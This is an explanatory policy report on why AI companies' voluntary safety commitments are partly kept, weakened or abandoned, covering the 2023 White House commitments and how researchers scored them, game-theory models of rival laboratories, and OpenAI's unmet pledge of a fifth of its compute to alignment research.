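# Why voluntary AI safety commitments are partly kept, weakened or abandoned

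## What AI companies have promised, and the ways a promise can fall short

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something specific that no law required at the time. Since 2023, frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) have made many such promises: to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, guard their systems against theft, pay for safety research, and stop training if their safeguards fall short.

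Some of these promises went to governments. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Companies also make promises to one another. One of the eight commits each signatory to setting up or joining a forum where developers work out shared safety standards. Other promises are made to the public, mainly in safety frameworks, which are documents that link dangerous capabilities of a company's models to the safeguards it promises. A company writes its own framework, judges whether it has kept to it, and can revise it alone. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the laboratories' voluntary commitments "failing" on accountability, because no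 outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the absence of such a body is a fact.

### Why promises came before law

Governments had several reasons to start with promises. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued in ITIF's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) that officials and companies can create and refine "soft law" much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to "rush to regulate" in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), asking how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also said that the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". In Washington, getting a bipartisan bill through Congress remained extremely difficult,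 as Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) reported.

A voluntary promise can also serve as a trial for later regulation. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by Wildeford, gives the example of early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built on them. The Biden administration described the commitments it secured from AI companies as "only a first step" towards binding obligations in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. When eight more companies signed that September, the administration called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional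 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Most of the legislation that the voluntary commitments were supposed to lead to has still not been passed. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still calling for a statute in July 2026, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not commit anyone to legislation. Its text, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that turning its steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops.

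A voluntary promise lets a company choose its method and apply one approach across several countries. It may also keep stricter rules away. Axios described voluntary commitments as an established tactic of technology companies for heading off legislation they dislike, and experimental evidence suggests the tactic can work. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) found that hearing about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes run by firms made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If that result carries over to AI, a company that wants to avoid a law has reason to bring its rivals into a pledge and keep its demands modest.

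Companies may have less cynical motives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that many AI companies would prefer to build safer systems than competition allows.

A company faces no penalty for breaking a promise that no law backs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists what a company can then do: decline to take part, claim to take part but change nothing, carry out only part of the promise, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. Even a willing company may struggle to keep a promise that also requires suppliers and rivals to act. The 2023 commitments called for some outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology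 or hold the companies to account.

### Four kinds of promise

How far an outsider can check a promise depends largely on whether the company has promised to publish something, carry out a process, spend resources, or refrain from something.

Promises to publish are the easiest to check. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its safety tests, limitations and effects on society. Anyone can see whether the report exists, when it came out and which topics it covers. It is harder to establish whether the tests were as thorough as the company claims.

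A promise to carry out a process is harder for the public to check. The standard example is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The 2023 signatories promised to use both their own staff and independent experts for this. The public learns that the testing took place from the company, or from the outside testers if their contracts let them discuss it.

Promises about spending are harder to check. The same companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity" and to "prioritize research" on risks to society, but neither promise includes an amount. Even when a company names an amount, the figures that would show whether it spent the money are in its internal accounts, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as published papers and staff departures.

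When a company promises not to do something, outsiders can detect a breach more easily if it happens in public. If a company promises to withhold a model and then releases it, the public finds out within hours. If it promises to pause training and then continues, the breach happens inside its own data centres, where outsiders are less likely to see it. Breaches are similarly hard to see when a company has promised to keep most employees away from a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it.

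Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published to score those that had signed the White House commitments, yet only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security and no public account of it therefore scored the same as a company with poor security. The researchers accept that companies can legitimately withhold some information, since security details can help an attacker and a company may not be free to release information it shares with a government. But they think most companies could disclose more without harming themselves.

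Any promise is easier to check if it has a deadline. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the signatories of that year's White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. In January, an outsider who knows nothing about auditing can at least ask who the auditor is.

### Partial delivery, weakening, defection and exit

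Larkfield, a fictional laboratory, joins an industry scheme and promises to give outside experts eight weeks with every new model before release, then publish what they find. In the first year, it gives the experts five weeks and publishes their findings a month late. This is partial delivery, which means doing some of what was promised, doing it late, or doing it in a weaker form. In the second year, Larkfield rewrites the promise so that experts get "a suitable period". This is weakening, which means changing a commitment to require less while staying in the scheme. In the third year, with the new wording still on its website, it releases a model that no outsider has seen. This is defection, which means breaking a commitment that is still in force, whether openly or in secret. In the fourth year, it announces that it is leaving the scheme, which is called exit.

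Strictly speaking, testing for five weeks instead of eight also breaks the promise. But it is useful to reserve the word "defection" for a company that does not do what it promised at all, or does the opposite, because testing too briefly is a different problem from no longer testing. The difference between defection and exit matters mostly to rivals, who can respond to an announced exit the same day, whereas a hidden defection may give the company months of advantage before anyone reacts.

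Some promises are too vague to clearly break. The companies that signed in 2023 "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what would clearly violate this, short of dismissing the team. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to build 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording before they could score anyone. The absence of a recorded breach of a vague promise is weak evidence of good conduct, because the promise may be a shallow commitment that requires little beyond what its signatories would have done anyway.

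Missed deadlines are also hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell at first whether the company is late or has abandoned its promise. If it eventually delivers, it has partly kept the promise. The harm depends on what happens in the meantime. A safety report published six months after a model's release comes too late for anyone who wanted to read it before using the model.

A company may also drop a promise from a document without announcing the change. This counts as weakening, because the company is still a participant but the old text no longer applies. Outsiders will discover the change only by comparing versions line by line. If the company broke the promise before replacing the text, it defected first and weakened the commitment afterwards.

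Vague commitments also cause problems for the companies. Askell and colleagues point out that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no definite point at which a company has broken it, and so nothing definite for the other parties to respond to. They add that a company can defect unintentionally if it fails to foresee the consequences of investing little in safety.

### Free riding and two games

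Being careful takes time and money, and others share the benefit. If one laboratory delays a model to test it properly, and this prevents an accident and preserves public trust, its rivals gain too. A rival that benefits without taking similar care is free riding. It may also reach customers first because of the careful laboratory's delay.

Askell and colleagues describe how this can spread. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. They may all end up in roughly the positions they started from, with riskier products. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better. Drug companies also care about speed but have not raced to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues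 attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

Two laboratories, A and B, are enough to show the structure. Each has promised to delay releasing new models so that outsiders can test them, and must decide whether to keep that promise. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

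**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both break their promises and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both kept them.

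If a company gains less from being the only one to break its promise, because customers would leave or because an accident caused by its haste would also damage its own business, its payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same.

**Assurance game**

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, a laboratory does best to keep a promise if it expects its rival to keep it, and to break it if it expects a breach. It is therefore stable for both laboratories to keep the promise or for both to break it, and which one occurs depends on what each believes about the other.

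Askell and colleagues put the choice in a formula. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will cooperate. Let *a* be the value to A of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone and *d* of mutual defection. Cooperation is rational for A when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

With the assurance game's payoffs, A should keep its promise if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its own. With the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs, A does better by breaking its promise, however likely B is to keep its own.

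Each term in the formula corresponds to one of five factors that, in their account, make cooperation between AI developers easier:

- high trust, a larger *p*;
- shared upside, a larger *a*;
- low exposure, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, which raises *b*;
- low advantage, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's restraint, which lowers *c*;
- shared downside, a worse result when everyone defects, which lowers *d*.

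Small changes in these payoffs can matter a good deal. If cooperating alone is worth 0.5 in the assurance game rather than 0, A does better to cooperate as long as it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do so. If instead defecting alone is worth 2.5 rather than 2, as it might be when the two laboratories are neck and neck, that threshold rises to two-thirds. Liability and regulation change the payoffs from outside by making it less profitable to cut corners. The paper recommends that companies themselves work together on shared research problems and open more of their development to oversight.

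Repetition also helps cooperation. Laboratories face the same choice with every new model, and the prospect of retaliation can make the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble those of an assurance game. The payoff tables are simplifications, since real companies can cooperate by degrees and there are more than two of them. Having more than two also raises the separate problem of how a coalition of rivals holds together when some can stay outside it.

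The right remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In an assurance game, a voluntary promise can hold if each company can see the others keeping theirs, so audits and disclosure are worth paying for. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by defecting whatever the others do, so better information doesn't help. The payoffs have to change, and a legal penalty is the obvious way to change them. Counting broken promises won't show which game the companies are in, because mutual defection is a stable outcome in both.

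Two theoretical papers suggest that greater danger from AI can make restraint easier to sustain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about rival states that has not been peer reviewed, sets out conditions under which racing is the only stable outcome. This situation, which the paper calls "Preemption", includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the rivals are nearly level. As the players come to see losing control of AI as more harmful, or as the prize for winning shrinks, they can move into a "Trust" situation, a coordination game like the one in the second table. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that share the risk of a disaster. In its main analysis, racing is an equilibrium at low risk and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, either is possible, and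 at high risk, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model.

Neither model shows which situation the laboratories are in, and the situation may vary with the promise. Publishing a test report is a small burden, so a developer should have little temptation to skip it while others comply. A company that pauses a training run could lose its lead, so the first table looks more plausible in that case.

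### The main commitments by date

- **July 2023:** OpenAI promises a fifth of the computing power it has secured to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make eight commitments to the White House; eight more follow in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic adopts a policy of pausing if its safeguards fall short, a commitment it withdraws in 2026.
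- **May 2024:** Companies at the AI Seoul Summit promise to publish safety frameworks; the number of signatories later reaches twenty.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign and which has the EU's AI Act behind it.
- **September 2026:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower development at the frontier, and the heads of rival laboratories voice support.
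- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

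## The 2023 White House commitments: what sixteen companies delivered

Outside researchers have checked the 2023 White House commitments more systematically than any other promises AI companies have made, scoring every signatory on every commitment.

### Eight promises, signed in three rounds

The document was only three pages long. In it, the companies agreed to:

1. red-team their models, with staff and outside experts, for risks including weapons development, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
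2. share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from outside thieves and from insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws, for example through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay for such reports;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images;
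6. report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of new models;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

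The scope of the commitments widened between the first two rounds. In July they covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not require a company to test or report on a model that only equalled GPT-4. In September the White House extended the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in companies well behind the leaders, including some that hardly train models.

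The White House said the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but it set no deadline for fulfilling them, appointed nobody to monitor progress and asked for no reports on it.

### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from a verbatim excerpt, with two to seven indicators per commitment, and wrote a test for each. To pass on external red-teaming, for instance, a company had to describe a structured exercise with outside experts, and a bug bounty did not count. To pass on "empowering trust and safety teams", it had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority.

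The researchers stopped collecting the companies' published evidence on 31 December 2024. They began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and product policies. Then they queried Perplexity, an AI search engine, about every combination of company and indicator, and read the pages it found. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let each company control its score through what it published. A zero meant that they had not found sufficient evidence. They acknowledge that companies sometimes take documents down or bury them deep in their websites.

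For indicators that concerned a particular model, the study used the company's flagship. This was o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. About half of the final scores were passes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes what Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement" less impressive. The researchers say ambiguous wording was a major cause of disagreement. A gap of one or two indicators between companies, or three to seven percentage points, therefore means little.

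### The scores

No company passed every indicator. OpenAI came closest, with 25 out of 30.

| Signed | Company scores (per cent) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

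The published paper gives the overall average as 54 per cent in its abstract and 53.3 per cent in its results, while the journal's web page for the paper still lists 52 per cent. The 53.3 per cent figure is the most reliable because it matches the researchers' table of individual scores, which contains 256 passes out of 480.

The companies did far better on some commitments than on others, as the detailed scores in the full version by Wang and colleagues show.

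| Commitment | Indicators | Average (per cent) | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 | 5 |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34 | 8 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17 or 23 | 11 |

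The two figures for model weight security differ because of Palantir. Wang and colleagues name it among the eleven companies that scored zero, but give it full marks by default in their detailed table because, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir gets zero and 23 per cent if it gets full marks. The same three indicators explain why Palantir's overall score is 37 per cent in the published list and 47 per cent in the detailed table. The group average of 44.6 per cent uses the higher score.

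OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on model weight security, each passing two of the three indicators. Apart from Palantir's default pass, only Anthropic passed the indicator on detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

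The July 2023 signatories scored about 24 points higher on average than the September group. They had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business already came closer to meeting the commitments.

The scores differ even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7. Inflection, which signed in the first round but was not a member, scored 37. Part of the gap exists because membership was enough to pass two of the information-sharing indicators, but removing those two narrows it only from about 34 points to about 30. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members keep their promises. Sixteen companies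 are too few to tell whether the Forum raises its members' scores or just attracts large developers that would have scored well anyway.

### How OpenAI scored 71 per cent on public reporting

The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators. The researchers judged OpenAI mainly on its announcement of o1, its usage policies and the o1 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

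| Did OpenAI report... | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| capabilities? | 1 | The o1 announcement described them |
| limitations? | 0 | The system card covered several safety problems but gave no comprehensive account of limitations |
| appropriate uses? | 0 | The usage policies covered only prohibited uses |
| inappropriate uses? | 1 | The usage policies listed them |
| safety evaluations? | 1 | The system card included them |
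| risks to society? | 1 | The system card assessed weapons risks and effects on different occupations |
| adversarial testing? | 1 | The system card gave results from external red-teaming |

A company that passes five of the seven indicators for this commitment scores 71 per cent on it. Each indicator is worth 14 points on this commitment but only 3.3 points of the overall score, which is the share of all 30 indicators that a company passed. Public reporting counts more than twice as much as model weight security in the overall score, only because its text yielded more indicators. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average across companies would fall to 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google.

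Cohere matched OpenAI's score of 71 per cent on public reporting, but it passed different indicators. Unlike OpenAI, it described its model's limitations and appropriate uses. However, its published safety tests covered toxic language and bias rather than severe dangers such as help with weapons, and it reported no adversarial testing of whether the model was fit for release. Anyone worried about catastrophic misuse would learn much more from OpenAI's documents.

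The researchers' standards could also vary within a single indicator. Google passed the indicator on limitations because a short section at the end of its technical report noted that there were some, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supported. OpenAI failed because its account was not comprehensive. If it had passed, it would have scored 86 per cent on this commitment.

### What the companies published and what they did

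Some of the eleven companies that scored zero on model weight security had published something relevant, but not enough to pass. Cohere said it gave only employees who needed it access to its cloud infrastructure, but the researchers wanted evidence about access to the weights themselves. Inflection described limits on access to its data and code, and failed for the same reason. Meta said it intended to introduce insider-threat detection but gave no evidence that it had done so.

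Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company passed each security indicator, so the others could presumably have disclosed as much. This argument is reasonable for indicators that a general statement would satisfy, since a company reveals very little to a thief by saying it has an insider-threat programme.

Secrecy is a weak explanation for low scores on two of the commitments, public reporting and third-party reporting. Public reporting is itself a promise to publish. The July 2023 group passed 76 per cent of its indicators and the September group 61 per cent, a smaller gap than in the overall scores. Third-party reporting includes bug bounties, which need publicity to attract reports, although some companies run invitation-only programmes. Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting, and all eight had signed in September 2023 or later. Those zero scores are better evidence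 of undelivered promises than the lower average on model weight security.

The scores can also overstate how well a company did. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Press reports did not count, so bad publicity could not lower a score. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, even though the Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that it rushed its internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024).

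Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the laboratories' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that left out important problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought the wording was so loose that such a bounty "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues estimated lower compliance, partly because they required published proof and wrote stricter tests than the commitments contained.

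The two assessments agree that Microsoft and Meta had not shown that they tested for self-replication, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta told Transformer that it did test its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might be a precursor to self-replication. The assessments conflict over OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman said it excluded problems with OpenAI's models, while Wang and colleagues gave it full marks because OpenAI had expanded it to include "model issues". Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so a change after Stein-Perlman's assessment can't explain the difference. Either Stein-Perlman or Wang and colleagues misread the programme's rules, or they meant different things by a problem with a model.

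Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues dispute several of the claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by releasing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers prefer Anthropic's web page, which lists each commitment alongside what the company has done about it, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its promises.

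To narrow the gap between disclosure and conduct, they recommend that every signatory publish a standard report, perhaps six months after signing, explaining what it did for each commitment and whether the commitment changed its behaviour. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them. Because someone outside the company would still need to check its report, they ask for disclosures that others can verify.

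### Commitments that did not suit every signatory

Eight of the sixteen companies had flagship models that produced no sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues still gave them full marks for the watermarking commitment. Apple, whose models did generate images, received zero. If this commitment were left out of the scoring, the average across all companies would fall from 53 to 47 per cent.

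Palantir benefited most from automatic passes, which made up half of the 14 passes in its detailed scores, four for watermarking and three for model weight security. Palantir builds software around other firms' models, so it was awkward to ask it to make the same promises as OpenAI. The commitments also fit poorly with companies that give their models away. The security commitment covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it stopped applying to a Llama model once Meta published the weights.

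Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to individual companies or to their role in the supply chain. The White House did something similar in 2024, when it secured separate commitments against image-based sexual abuse and gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

A high score shows that a company acted in line with a commitment, but the company may have had other reasons for doing so. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that wants customers has to say what its product can do.

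Some of the evidence predates the commitments. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with supporting work on society's greatest challenges, citing a 2022 document about a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University. They cited a 2019 source for Salesforce's work on protecting children. Both companies may well have continued this work after signing, but the commitments did not cause them to start it.

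Prem Trivedi, policy director at New America's Open Technology Institute, told FedScoop (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024) that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing". The article added that many covered issues the companies were likely to be working on already. If so, the commitments were largely shallow, and even a perfect score would be weak evidence that voluntary promises can make a company do something costly.

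Some evidence suggests that the commitments had an effect. Google published a progress update in 2023, and Salesforce published one in 2024, reporting improvements to its red-teaming and less toxic output from one feature. The commitments probably encouraged both updates, but it is harder to know whether they encouraged the work the updates described. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. Wang and colleagues still gave it zero for red-teaming because it hadn't shown which risks the internal exercises covered or how it had organised the external ones.

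Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing the companies' behaviour before and after, or comparing them with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. One possible comparison is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. FedScoop noted that xAI had never publicly appeared among the signatories, but could not establish whether the White House had asked it to join.

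### After the change of government

In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep the promises they had made under Joe Biden. Only three clearly indicated they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

Others responded without answering the question. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI. Amazon and Salesforce gave general assurances about responsible AI. IBM said it would keep arguing for protections that did not burden companies with requirements such as mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop published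 no response from the other seven.

The three companies that gave clear assurances all scored below the average in Wang and colleagues' assessment, and the four highest scorers gave none. A company's willingness to repeat a promise was therefore a poor indicator of how much evidence it had published of keeping it. Silence was also weak evidence that a company intended to drop its commitments, because companies had an obvious reason to avoid publicly endorsing the outgoing president's AI policy just before his opponent took office.

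The experts FedScoop interviewed differed on how much the change would matter. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Trivedi expected less pressure on them to disclose how they trained their models and considered the risks. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas covered, even if the commitments disappeared. These predictions are compatible, since a company may keep testing its models because customers expect it but publish less about the tests once officials stop asking.

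The commitments formally remain in place, because Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel them, as Wang and colleagues point out, and Congress has not passed the kind of law that would have replaced them. But the Biden administration's main way of following up was, in its own words, to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and that ended when it left office. Trump had little reason to press companies over promises made to his predecessor, and in September 2026 he obtained a separate accord.

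Some of the promises also relied on government bodies that a new administration could change. All sixteen companies passed the indicator on joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing information with the government because they had agreements with the same institute. If an administration ended these arrangements, companies could fall short without choosing to change anything themselves.

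The scores cannot show whether companies became less diligent under Trump, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before he took office.

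## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment research

Sixteen days before signing the White House commitments, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power ("compute") to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. This promise was more exact than the White House commitments, on which OpenAI was the top scorer. OpenAI made it alone, so it could not blame a rival for failing to match it. Keeping the promise depended on how its executives allocated the company's chips.

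### What OpenAI wrote

The promise appeared on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The two were to lead a new team, Superalignment, and aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. Their plan depended on computing power because they intended to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

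The post states the promise in two ways. In the first paragraph, just after introducing the new team, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the team will receive the compute. Later, it dedicates the same 20 per cent "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and adds that it expects "many teams to contribute". Under this second wording, OpenAI could give some of the compute to other teams working on the same problem.

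Both versions promise a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Neither gives the total amount in chips, hours or dollars, and "secured" might include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Journalists interpreted this differently. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include future purchases, while The Decoder wrote of "today's secured computing power".

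### A fifth of what?

Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, according to a source cited by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune. It could have meant a fifth in each of the four years, or only "5% a year", which would add up to a fifth by the end.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing to spend in the first year after such a promise, and its capacity triples every year. The table compares the source's two readings of the promise with the most generous one, a fifth of all the computing the laboratory ever has. Percentages are shares of that year's total.

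| Year | Total compute | A fifth of everything | A fifth of first-year compute, every year | A fifth of first-year compute, spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 180 (20%) | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 (20%) | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

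Alignment research would get forty times as much computing power under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous. Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. If capacity only doubled each year, the total would be 1,500 units, and the two readings with a fixed base would come to 5.3 and 1.3 per cent of it.

The promise also left open when the team would get the computing power. Kahn's source thought it might get "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of the rest in the fourth. In the last column of the table, that could mean one unit a year for three years and then 17 units in the fourth, or about 0.6 per cent of what the laboratory has by then. The laboratory would have kept its promise while giving up very little of its computing power. But the researchers would have had almost nothing for three of the four years, which defeats the purpose of a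 four-year plan.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with actual figures, because the company did not say how much compute it had secured. Its later contracts suggest how fast the total has grown. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren lists $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. OpenAI agreed to all of these purchases well after July 2023, so the promise, as worded, does not require it to give any of that compute to alignment research.

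### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year after announcing the team. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), also writing for Fortune, cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. OpenAI presented this as an improvement on keeping the researchers "cloistered", the word Holmes used in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

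Leike's posts are the best public evidence that the team was short of computing power, because he ran the team and made the claim under his own name, but he gave no percentage.

The evidence that OpenAI fell far short of its promise comes from anonymous sources. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew instead on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said senior staff routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn.

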